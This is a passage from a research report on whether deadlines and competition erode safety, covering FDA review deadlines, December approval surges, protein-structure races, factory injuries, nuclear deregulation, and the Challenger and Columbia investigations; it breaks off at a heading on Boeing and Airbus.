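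In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues studied the question again, using 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They controlled for the disease, the drug's priority status and novelty, and the company's experience, and found large differences in withdrawals and boxed warnings. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis omitted obvious confounding variables and contained several clear data errors. When they corrected for both, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), Schick, Miller and colleagues studied 219 drugs from an internal FDA database and again found no relationship.

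The table shows the odds of each problem for deadline approvals divided by the odds for other drugs, so 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence intervals, in brackets, and the FDA's odds ratios were calculated from the published figures.

| Analysis | Drugs | Safety withdrawal | New boxed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA data, to 2007 | 314 | 2.2 (0.7 to 7.4) | 1.4 (0.6 to 3.1) |
| Carpenter and colleagues, 2012 | 337 | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |
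| Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017 | 219 | No association | No association |

The FDA's figures are compatible both with no effect and with a sevenfold increase in withdrawals, although they are often taken as a refutation. A study would need about 800 drugs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 2.7% to 5.4%, and the FDA's data contain 314 drugs from twelve years of applications. The 2012 estimates are probably too high, because only a large difference can reach statistical significance in a sample this small. A modest increase in problems remains plausible, but nobody has shown a large increase consistently across datasets.

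Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, identifies the 2017 critics as FDA staff, including the head of the office that monitors drugs after approval. They had a reason to defend their own agency's reviews, but also better access to its records.

Schick, Miller and colleagues also drew a conclusion about link 4. They thought reviewers could not have detected the later problems from the data they had, so the problems might have been unavoidable. If so, reviewers would not have found them even with more time. But the researchers tested only features that are easy to count, such as the number of patients in the trials. A reviewer who reads the file closely may notice a danger that these features don't reveal.

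### Do difficult drugs simply take longer?

Drugs approved just before a deadline could have more problems even if reviewers didn't rush. A drug with clean trial results may be approved in month four, while reviewers may debate one with worrying results until the deadline.

Other studies fit this explanation. HealthDay reported research in which treatments approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, while those reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. If speed by itself were dangerous, the treatments reviewed quickly should have had a higher rate. According to AJMC, a trade publication, a later study found that drugs with reviews of more than 400 days had their first safety action in about a sixth of the time other drugs took.

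Of the six drugs on the FDA's list of withdrawn drugs that were not deadline approvals, four had needed two or three rounds of review. The comparison group therefore mixes easy drugs with ones that reviewers had already sent back, and the resulting bias could go in either direction.

Comparing all drugs approved before and after the 1992 law avoids this problem, but the results conflict. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* found 26.7 new boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs after the law, compared with 21.2 before it, but did not establish the cause. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* found no significant difference in boxed warnings. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the deadlines, because the same law also funded more reviewers.

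There is a little direct evidence of shortcuts (link 3). In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors described a rush to finish drug labels at the end of a review. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisory committees about fewer drugs once it had deadlines. It seemed to consult them least about drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

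### December, month-ends and holidays

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) studies hurried drug reviews without relying on the review clock. It looks at times when people like to finish outstanding work, such as around Thanksgiving and the end of the year. How hard a drug is to review determines how long its review takes, but has no obvious connection with these dates.

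The data covered 3,312 US applications approved between January 1980 and September 2016, and 4,871 approvals in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to June 2014. December had 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly across months. In the United States, the period from the 21st to the end of the month had 45% more approvals than either of the earlier ten-day periods. The extra day in longer months can explain at most about 4 percentage points of that difference.

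Approvals also rose before holidays, but only where people celebrate them. In the week before Thanksgiving, approvals were unusually high in the United States and slightly low elsewhere. In the week before Lunar New Year, they rose in Asia but not in Western countries. Formal targets cannot easily explain this pattern. The FDA reports its output by a fiscal year ending in September, so a yearly quota would produce a rush then, not in December.

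Cohen and colleagues then counted reports of adverse events, which doctors, patients and companies file when they suspect a drug has harmed someone. They compared drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The percentages below are converted from their estimates on a logarithmic scale. The figures in the last column are adjusted for how widely people used each drug.

| When the drug won approval | All US reports | All EU reports | US reports of deaths |
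|---|---|---|---|
| December | +23% | +18% | +24% |
| Last part of any month | +24% | +8% | +9% |
| Week before Thanksgiving | +144% | −27% | +226% |

Drugs approved in December had even more reports in years when December accounted for a larger share of approvals. When that share was nine percentage points higher, there were about 10% more reports per December drug. This is what one would expect if a bigger backlog led to more hurried reviews.

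### How well does the hurry explanation hold up?

Cohen and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that reviewers leave the hardest drugs until the end of the year, but drugs approved in December were no more likely to have an unusual chemical structure or to act on a new biological target. This is reasonable evidence against that explanation, though a drug can be hard to assess for other reasons, such as ambiguous trial results.

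Companies might also time their weakest applications so that decisions are due in December, by filing standard applications in February and priority ones in June. The researchers found no surge in approved applications filed in those months, and drugs due for a decision in December did not have significantly more reported adverse events. The second result is imprecise, since the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 41% fewer reports to 31% more.

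The popularity of some drugs probably doesn't explain the December increase in US reports. Drugs that more people take attract more reports, but when the researchers adjusted for prescriptions and other features of the drug, the increase grew from 23% to 41%. But the US reports date only from 2004 onwards, so for a drug approved in 1985, they cover its use about two decades later, when doctors had had years to learn its risks.

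The size of the effect also depends heavily on the statistical method. In a Poisson regression, which the mining researchers also used as a check, December drugs have about twice as many US reports, instead of 23% more. With the same method, the increase in Europe could be due to chance.

One of the paper's checks uses US drugs approved in the week before Lunar New Year, when American reviewers have no reason to hurry. These drugs should have typical numbers of reports. Their total was typical, but they had 67% more reports of deaths, a statistically significant difference. Only about 60 US drugs were approved in that week over the whole period, so a few unusual ones could be responsible. The same could be true of the Thanksgiving result, which is based on roughly 90 drugs.

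The margins of error may also be too narrow. A drug that treats several diseases appears several times in the data, and the researchers accounted for similarities between drugs for the same disease but not for repeated entries of the same drug. The surge in approvals is therefore much more certain than the increase in harm.

Rejected drugs are missing from both lines of research. Cohen and colleagues could not see when regulators rejected an application, so they could not tell whether reviewers lowered their standards in December or just made more decisions overall. They suggest that hurried reviewers lean towards approval because officials and the press count approvals, while the harm from a bad one may take years to appear. Carpenter and colleagues point to an incentive to reject, since rejecting a drug before the deadline returns the work to the company at little risk to the FDA's reputation.

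Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The lower figure assumes 77 December drug approvals a year in the United States and the EU, 1,200 reports per drug, 20% excess reports, and deaths in 7.6% of reports. But the paper's totals imply only about 44 approvals in an average December, even including Asia, which would reduce the lower figure to about 800. The calculation also assumes that the drug caused every death in the excess reports, but a report records only a suspicion that it did.

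### When is faster review worth its cost?

A slow review also leads to deaths if the drug works. In *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), the US think tank ITIF cites the rapid approval of COVID-19 vaccines as a sign of what quicker procedures can achieve. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall. Cohen and colleagues also note that if regulators are usually too cautious, a rushed review could bring them closer to the right standard, even if it led to more adverse events.

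Suppose a drug would prevent 1,200 deaths a year, and a deadline brings it to patients two months sooner, saving 200 lives. Suppose the hurry also adds three percentage points to the chance that reviewers miss a danger that will kill 5,000 people. That adds 150 expected deaths, so the faster review is worth it. If the drug would prevent only 600 deaths a year, releasing it two months sooner would save 100 lives, and the faster review would do more harm than good.

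Much shorter reviews could change the answer again. The FDA's pilot scheme of national priority vouchers allows one to two months for a review, which the consumer group Public Citizen calls dangerously short. Studies of six- to twelve-month deadlines cannot show whether it is, and the good record of drugs that happened to pass quickly doesn't show that difficult ones could be reviewed safely in the same time.

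A December rush relaxes scrutiny because of the date, not because of how much patients need the drug, so the possible benefits of speed don't justify it. Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting each month's approvals to twice the average of the previous eleven months. Alternatively, when regulators approve a drug just before year-end or a long holiday, they could review it again afterwards, before the company can sell it.

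## Does competition itself make people and firms take less care?

Competition makes people take less care when most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. The best evidence comes from biologists racing to publish the shapes of proteins. They did lower-quality work on the most promising proteins. The evidence on firms is more mixed. Competition from Chinese imports led to more injuries at small American factories, but US nuclear plants did not become less safe, and may have become safer, after they entered a competitive market.

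Unlike the studies of drug reviewers, research on scientific races can test links 1 to 3 of the causal chain together.

### The race to solve protein structures

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets more credit than the second, and teams usually keep their progress secret.

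With protein structures, it is possible to separate how well researchers did the work from how interesting it is, which is hard in most fields. A team grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it, and adjusts a model of the atoms until it fits the resulting pattern. The team can improve the result by spending longer on the crystal or the model. It then deposits the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that calculates or checks the quality scores itself, so the team can't inflate them.

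Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into one index:

- **Resolution** measures how much detail the X-ray data contain.
- **R-free** measures how badly the model fits the roughly 10% of the data that the team set aside and did not use to build it.
- **Ramachandran outliers** are places where the protein's backbone bends at an unlikely angle, which usually means the model is wrong there.

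They also needed to estimate how promising each project looked before it started. They predicted how often other scientists would cite the resulting structure in its first three years, using only facts known beforehand, such as the protein's type, its species of origin and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explained only about 18% of the variation in citation rankings, but scientists choosing a project can't foresee its success perfectly either.

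The main comparison covered 16,215 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of promise with projects at the 10th. The more promising projects had about a 10% chance of being in a race, compared with 6% for the others. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, when a typical project took 1.8 years, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If scores follow a bell curve, a structure that far below average scores worse than about three quarters of all structures.

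When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, quality was still about half a standard deviation lower on the promising ones. This suggests that the gap doesn't arise only because careless scientists prefer promising projects. The difference in time shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

### Are promising proteins just harder?

Promising proteins might also score badly because they are harder to solve. Large proteins are usually harder, but adjusting for size reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth.

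A better check is to look at teams that had less reason to race. Structural genomics groups received public funding to solve the structures of many different kinds of protein and make later discoveries easier. They published papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other teams, mostly at universities or companies. If promising proteins are harder to solve, the structural genomics groups should also do worse on them, and any additional drop in quality among the other teams is more likely to come from competition.

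The table shows how results changed between the least and most promising projects, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Change from low to high promise | Structural genomics groups | Other teams | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 1.8 months longer | 2.5 months shorter | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.26 lower | 0.65 lower | 0.39 |

The two kinds of team did work of similar quality on the least promising proteins. The gap appeared as the proteins became more promising, as one would expect if competition caused it.

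Hill and Stein prefer this estimate of about 0.4 standard deviations, and consider it conservative because the publicly funded groups may have raced a little too. But the comparison assumes that promising proteins are harder than others by the same amount for both kinds of team. The estimate could be too high if the other teams chose promising proteins that were difficult in ways a protein's size doesn't show. The time figures are less reliable than the quality figures because they leave out the months spent growing the crystal and include time spent writing a paper.

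A more direct test gave a weaker result. Teams that turned out to be in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were almost the same quality. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that recorded races are a poor measure of this fear because a race is recorded only if a second team had nearly finished too.

To get around this problem, they compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins attract more competition because they matter more for medicine, and they were slightly simpler on average. They were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, teams finished them about two months sooner, and quality was 0.2 standard deviations lower. The lower quality fits the idea that competition reduces care. But if the extra races explain the whole difference in quality, going from no chance of a race to a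 certain one would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Human proteins probably differ in some other way, or scientists fear many more races than the archive records.

### What scientists say they would do

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine they had promising early results. The researchers told some, chosen at random, that a rival was almost certainly working on a very similar project, and told others that almost certainly nobody was.

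| Average answer | Rival unlikely | Rival likely |
|---|---|---|
| Months to finish and submit the paper | 17 | 11 |
| Quality checks they would do | – | 3.4% fewer |

The "checks" were six tasks, such as repeating the key experiments and reviewing the code. The drop was somewhat larger, between 5% and 10%, for repeating the main experiment or running additional ones.

Because the researchers assigned the rival at random, harder projects cannot explain these differences. The answers suggest that rivalry has a large effect on dates and a much smaller effect on which checks people plan to do. Scientists said they would save a third of the time while keeping nearly all the checks. They may have planned to work longer hours, put other projects aside, or do each check less thoroughly, which a list of tasks would not show.

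The survey asked about hypothetical situations, and only about a tenth of the structural biologists who received it completed it. People may also be reluctant to admit that they would skip a check. Hill and Stein sent the same questions to scientists in other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology. Competition reduced planned checks in most of these fields, so the response doesn't seem peculiar to structural biology.

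### Why a careful scientist might hurry

Hill and Stein explain these results with a model in which scientists want as much credit as possible and must decide when to stop improving their work. A simplified version shows how the choice works. Suppose that after time *m*, the quality of a project is:

quality = 1 − e^(−*m*)

Quality rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. Waiting has two costs. Credit is worth less the later it comes, and a rival may publish first, in which case this simplified version gives the slower team nothing. Let *k* be the sum of the two rates at which waiting reduces the expected reward. The scientist then chooses *m* to make this as large as possible:

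expected reward = e^(−*km*) × (1 − e^(−*m*))

The best time to stop is when the gain from a little more work exactly equals the loss from waiting:

e^(−*m*) = *k* × (1 − e^(−*m*))

Solving for *m* gives:

best time = ln((1 + *k*) ÷ *k*)

quality at that time = 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

If impatience alone contributes 0.1 to *k*, adding the risk of being beaten changes the result as follows:

| Risk of being beaten, per unit of time | *k* | Best time to stop | Quality |
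|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.79 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Nobody in the model is lazy or dishonest, but with a risk of 0.4, a scientist who cares only about credit should spend less than half as long on the project and accept quality of 0.67 instead of 0.91.

A more valuable project raises the reward for working fast and for working slowly by the same proportion, so value does not appear in the formula for the best time and alone gives no reason to hurry. In the full model, scientists still rush the most valuable projects most, because they invest more in starting them, which makes a rival more likely, and the rival is the reason to hurry.

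In the full model, the runner-up also gets some credit. If the slower team in the example kept half of the reward, the best quality at a risk of 0.4 would be about 0.81 instead of 0.67. Some journals, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, have tried to do something similar by promising not to penalise a paper because a rival published the same result shortly before.

### Do later teams repair the damage?

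A rough structure may be good enough to show what a protein does, but designing a drug requires more detail. About 35% of the structures from teams outside the publicly funded groups did not meet a suggested resolution standard for drug design.

Hill and Stein found that later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, counting the best version of each structure eventually deposited. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average. A better structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment, and they estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. That range depends on attributing the repeated work to racing, although scientists may also solve a structure again because their equipment has improved.

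### A game with a rival

Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, assigned rivals at random in a laboratory, which nobody could do in the archive. They had 260 students at Arizona State University look at a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding yellow or blue, and guess which colour was more common. Students could turn over one tile per second before guessing. They gained a point for a correct guess and lost one for a wrong guess, and points were worth money.

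Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others played against the record of an earlier student who had played alone. If the earlier student had already guessed a grid correctly, the slower player could neither gain nor lose a point on it.

Students with a rival turned over 3.7 fewer tiles before guessing, and their chance of being right fell by about 7 percentage points (plausibly anywhere from 3 to 11). The journal approved the hypotheses and methods before data collection began, so Tiokhin and Derex could not choose their tests to fit the results.

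Tiokhin and Derex also tested whether rivalry makes people work harder, which might make up for hurrying. Half of the students had to solve an arithmetic problem before turning over each tile, so they could beat a rival either by calculating faster or by looking at fewer tiles. Students facing a rival looked at fewer tiles but calculated no faster. The test of effort was inconclusive by the standard the researchers had set in advance, and earlier experiments had found that competition increases effort. Tiokhin and Derex suggest that guessing sooner was the easier way to win.

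Experiments on choices between uncertain options had similar results. *Rivals in the dark* reports that people gathered far less information before choosing when somebody else might take the better option first. In its simulations, gathering very little was sensible for people who expected rivals to choose quickly and for people who had no idea how long rivals would take. Secrecy alone can therefore encourage haste, even if the rivals are being careful.

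The tile game leaves out much of what makes people careful at work. Players had no reputation to protect, and a wrong answer did not make the next grid harder. Tiokhin and Derex suspect that people would take more care if later problems depended on earlier answers, as they often do in science.

### Imports and injuries in American factories

Firms also compete in ways other than racing to finish first. In *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health*, McManus and Schaur (2014) studied how injuries at US factories changed as imports of competing Chinese goods grew between 1996 and 2007.

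They start from the idea that a manager can get more output from workers by spending less effort on safety. The resulting injuries lead to higher insurance premiums, legal claims and lost experience, but mostly later. A firm that closes next year will not pay costs due in three years. Competition that threatens a firm's survival therefore lowers the expected cost of injuries to the firm.

Suppose an injury will cost a firm $30,000 in three years. If the firm has a 95% chance of surviving each year, the expected cost is about $25,700. If the chance falls to 70%, the expected cost is about $10,300, so a $15,000 safety measure that prevents the injury no longer saves the firm money.

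Imports can rise because Americans want more of a product. That demand would also keep American factories busy, which could itself cause injuries. McManus and Schaur therefore used two measures designed to isolate changes from outside the factories: the growth in imports that came from China's increased ability to supply them, and a 2001 change in US tariff policy towards China.

Over five years, Chinese imports grew by 128% in the average industry. An increase of that size raised the growth in injury rates by about 13 percentage points at the smallest tenth of factories and about 10 points at the median factory. The largest factories showed no significant effect. The tariff measure gave a smaller average effect at the smallest factories, 6 points over five years. Across all factories, McManus and Schaur estimate 0.51 additional injuries and illnesses a year per 100 workers, or about 7% of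 all cases in manufacturing.

The pattern fits their explanation, since small firms are usually the most likely to close. But it doesn't prove that managers cut safety measures, because workers who fear for their jobs may also push themselves harder. Such workers may also hide injuries, in which case the true increase would be larger.

This doesn't contradict the finding that metal mines had more injuries when prices were high, because a boom and a threat of closure can both make safety less attractive compared with output.

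### Airlines

Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) found a similar pattern among 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines had higher rates of accidents and incidents, and the relationship was strongest among the smaller carriers. This is only indirect evidence about competition, because an airline can also lose money through a recession or expensive fuel. Accident rates also continued to fall after the United States let airlines compete freely on fares and routes from 1978, so competition did not lead to a general collapse in safety.

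Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) found little sign that aviation companies were racing to the bottom in their use of AI. They had been slow to put AI into the systems that keep aircraft safe, partly because of strict regulation. This is a counterexample to the idea that competition always leads to haste, but it doesn't show that the companies would have moved as slowly without a regulator.

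### Nuclear plants in a competitive market

Nuclear power is the clearest contrary case. From the late 1990s, about half of US reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics expected the new owners to cut corners. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared these reactors before and after the sale with those that stayed under price regulation.

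Safety seemed to improve at reactors with new owners. They had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events" (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction), and their workers received less radiation. Hausman notes that the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

The plants also produced more electricity. NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* summarises research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, who found that operating efficiency rose by 10 percentage points, mainly because reactors spent fewer days shut down.

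Hausman thinks the two improvements have the same cause. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so every day of operation is very profitable at market prices. A safety incident can close the plant for a long time, and the owner loses that profit. Under the old rules, utilities could recover their costs through regulated prices, so they had less to lose from a shutdown.

The improvement is in dispute. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed the initiating events after correcting what they considered errors in data and method. The effect became much smaller, and was not statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. An improvement that depends on two years of data is weak evidence that competition made plants safer. But neither analysis supports the critics' prediction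 that safety would get worse.

The case also differs from a race because the reactors were already built and licensed, and an owner gains nothing by generating electricity before a competitor does. The sales changed the owners as well as the market, so better management may account for some of the improvement.

### What makes carelessness expensive?

The simplified model of scientific races can show what difference a penalty makes. Suppose the team that publishes first also pays *c* times the amount by which its work falls short of perfect quality, in the same units as its reward. The best quality becomes:

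quality = 1 − *k* ÷ ((1 + *k*) × (1 + *c*))

With *k* at 0.5, a penalty of *c* = 1 raises quality from 0.67 to 0.83. A penalty of about 2.7 is needed to bring quality back to 0.91, the level without a rival or a penalty. Competition still lowers quality when there is a penalty, but by less. The tile game is consistent with this. A wrong guess lost as much as a right one earned, and students with a rival were still less accurate.

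The regulator can shut down an unsafe nuclear plant, so carelessness may cost the owner money while the plant is still profitable. The threatened factories faced a weaker penalty, because much of the cost of an injury comes later, when they might already have closed.

Customers can also punish carelessness, but only if they can see it and care about it. Households cannot tell from their electricity which reactor had a malfunction, so customers probably did little to make nuclear plants safe. Making quality visible may not be enough to prevent carelessness. Anyone can look up a protein structure's quality scores, yet scientists still hurried because the first team got so much of the credit.

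Liability also gives a company too little reason to prevent an accident that would cost far more than it could ever pay. Hausman therefore thinks nuclear plants need strict safety rules in any kind of market, and warns that the results might not hold if the rules became weaker. They also might not hold at a plant about to close, whose owner has no future profits to protect and may decide a repair is no longer worth making. Hausman also could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, only the smaller events that presumably go with it.

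## What did the Challenger, Columbia and 737 MAX investigations find about schedule pressure?

Investigators found heavy pressure on all three programmes, but much less evidence that it changed the decisions that led to the deaths. The evidence is most direct for the 737 MAX, where internal documents link commercial pressure to particular design choices. That pressure was more about cost and pilot training than deadlines.

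The evidence across the three cases is a mix of documents written before the accidents, testimony given afterwards, and investigators' own inferences. The documents are the most reliable because hindsight could not affect them.

### Challenger and the flight rate

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets had several segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in *Challenger*'s right-hand booster. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing the crew of seven.

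The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, devoted a chapter of its 1986 report to pressure. NASA had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and cheap, which required many flights. An early plan called for a weekly launch, and in 1985 NASA still projected 24 launches a year by 1990. The nine missions of 1985 strained the programme, and the commission doubted that NASA could have flown the 15 scheduled for 1986.

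The strain was well documented, though it did not make the O-rings fail. Because spares were short, 45 of the roughly 300 parts *Challenger* needed came from other shuttles. Many contract workers put in 72 hours a week or more. Fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before another shuttle was due to lift off on 6 January.

The short gap between flights came closer to affecting the launch decision. NASA held *Challenger*'s formal readiness review on 15 January, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters and found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring in one of the joints, which the reviewers could not have known. Knowing might not have changed the decision, since NASA had seen such erosion before and kept flying.

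The commission also found a clear example of a safety shortcut in preparations for two shuttle flights that never took place. The shuttles were due to carry a rocket stage called Centaur in May 1986, and missing that launch period would have meant waiting a year for the planets to line up again. In the rush, NASA left out safety improvements planned for a later version of Centaur. After the Challenger accident, it set aside more than $75 million to add them.

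The commission was cautious about whether the flight rate affected engineering judgement. It wrote that the need to meet commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". It found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pushed for the launch, and rejected a rumour that NASA wanted the crew to speak live during the president's State of the Union address.

The House Committee on Science and Technology was blunter in its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986). It concluded that the drive for 24 flights a year had "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations", and accepted that Congress had helped create the pressure. It also found that engineers had recognised the faulty joint early enough to redesign it before the accident, but that schedules and costs had taken priority over safety. NASA kept flying while it worked through a 27-month programme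 of repairs.

The same report described the fundamental problem as several years of poor technical decisions by managers who had the relevant information. The two conclusions are compatible if schedule pressure made managers more willing to accept weak analysis, but managers can also accept weak analysis without that pressure.

### The night before the launch

The most direct evidence about the launch decision is testimony about a teleconference on 27 January. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, feared that cold O-rings would be too stiff to seal the joints quickly enough. They recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. A lot of soot had blown past the seals on that flight.

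The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard from both NASA and Thiokol participants in the call. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning but would not recommend launching against its advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, challenged the data and at some point that evening asked whether Thiokol expected NASA to wait until April.

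Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Then the most senior manager, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made Thiokol's final decision to recommend launching.

The commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". This finding concerns commercial pressure on a supplier and doesn't establish how much the schedule influenced the customer.

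Mulloy's remark about April is the best-known evidence of schedule pressure. He testified that the shuttle had flown 24 times with no temperature limit for the joints, and that Thiokol was in effect proposing a new limit the night before a launch. A 53°F limit might have kept the shuttle on the ground until spring. On this account, the argument was more about a rule for every winter flight than about launching the next morning. Earlier that day, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon.

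That explanation still involves schedule pressure, because a ban on cold-weather launches matters far more to an agency trying to fly 15 times a year. But it suggests the pressure came from the flight rate rather than from one date.

The people involved disagreed about how much pressure there was. Boisjoly thought management was under a lot of pressure to launch, but when asked where it came from, he could cite only the tone of NASA's comments. Mason said those comments had made little difference. Mulloy doubted that anyone at Thiokol's offices in Utah had heard the remark about April. If he was right, it could not have influenced the managers who changed the recommendation. But when an interviewer asked Mason about the remark, he did not deny hearing it.

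The testimony that the burden of proof shifted is stronger, because both Lund and Boisjoly described it. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that the boosters were ready. That night, Lund said, the company was instead trying to prove that they would fail, and "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The available data could not have met that standard, because soot had also blown past the seals on a launch at 75°F and no joint had yet failed completely. Barkett and colleagues think the burden of proof has shifted in the same way at AI companies.

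Marshall's managers did not tell the officials in charge of the launch about Thiokol's objections. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that they would not have launched if they had known about the temperature concern. So even after Thiokol dropped its objections, passing them on might have prevented the accident.

### Vaughan's explanation

Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers followed NASA's rules and believed the risk of launching was acceptable, because they had gradually come to see damaged seals as normal. She rejects the idea that they knew the launch was too dangerous and broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

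The process began when O-rings first came back from a flight with damage the design was not supposed to allow. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and recorded the risk as acceptable. Similar damage on later flights fell within the range they had already accepted, and when worse damage appeared, they analysed it and widened the range.

The engineers had some grounds for this. Mason told the commission about tests in which an O-ring still sealed after pieces up to an eighth of an inch deep were cut out of it. On the night of the teleconference, Thiokol's managers reasoned that the seal could survive three times the worst erosion so far. But such tests provide little evidence about whether a cold O-ring will move into place in time.

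Vaughan and the commission disagree about how to interpret NASA's waivers. In July 1985, NASA imposed a launch constraint because of the damaged seals, so the shuttle could not fly until somebody resolved the problem or formally waived the constraint. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The commission thought such waivers came at the expense of safety. Vaughan argues that a waiver was an ordinary procedure with recorded reasons, and that using one followed the rules.

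Production pressure still matters in this account, but it works over years. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises Vaughan's view that the agency's culture demanded production, businesslike efficiency, obedience to the hierarchy and rule-following. In such a culture, stopping to redesign a joint needs a stronger justification than flying again. By the time of the teleconference, this pressure could influence a decision even if the people making it didn't feel hurried.

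Unlike deliberate rule-breaking, this explains why managers launched *Challenger* despite having a great deal to lose if it was destroyed. They had little reason to launch if they expected that to happen. This explanation also changes how link 3 of the causal chain might look in practice, because people may weaken a safety check without deciding to take a shortcut.

But the explanation, like Rasmussen's model, is hard to test, because it fits managers whether or not they felt pressure. The history of one programme also cannot show whether NASA would have stopped to fix the joint if it had planned six flights a year instead of 15.

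### Columbia and the space-station date

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry. Engineers saw the foam strike on film and wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Foam had hit shuttles before without causing a disaster, and NASA had come to accept these strikes, much as it had accepted damaged O-rings.

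The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found "intense schedule pressure driven by an artificial requirement". NASA had to deliver Node 2, the module that would complete the core of the American part of the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004. The board wrote, in a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2003), that the White House and Congress had put NASA "on probation". The agency had to show that it could keep to its schedules and budget, or construction might stop after Node 2. Managers brushed aside suggestions that the date would be hard to meet, and NASA distributed a screen saver that counted down to it.

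The board's *Executive Summary* mentions more than 30,000 documents and 200 formal interviews. Even with this much material, the board heard opposite accounts of schedule pressure from managers and staff. Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, quotes the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, as saying that every manager denied there was any, while every worker said there was a lot. Managers may not feel pressured by a date they chose, or may not want to admit it. Workers may blame the schedule for other problems. The countdown and the emphasis on the date in NASA's plans make the workers' account more convincing.

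It is harder to show that the date affected how managers handled the foam. The board looked at two decisions in particular. In October 2002, foam from another shuttle's tank hit one of its boosters, and NASA let the next flights go ahead before dealing with the cause. Grounding the fleet would have threatened the Node 2 date. Then, while *Columbia* was in orbit, managers worried about how the latest strike would affect later flights. *Columbia*'s science mission carried no parts for the station, but serious damage would have delayed the flights that did.

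The board thought the date might have subtly influenced both decisions. This is a reasonable inference, but investigators did not find a manager who refused to get pictures because of the date. Managers also believed that foam was too light to do serious harm, which gave them little reason to ask for pictures, whatever the schedule. Pressure might have made that belief more attractive, as in Vaughan's account of *Challenger*.

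The board itself drew this comparison, but that doesn't independently confirm Vaughan's view because, according to NASA's history, she largely wrote the chapter that made it. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003) reports that the board also named politics, budgets and complacent managers as causes alongside the schedule.

### Boeing's race with Airbus

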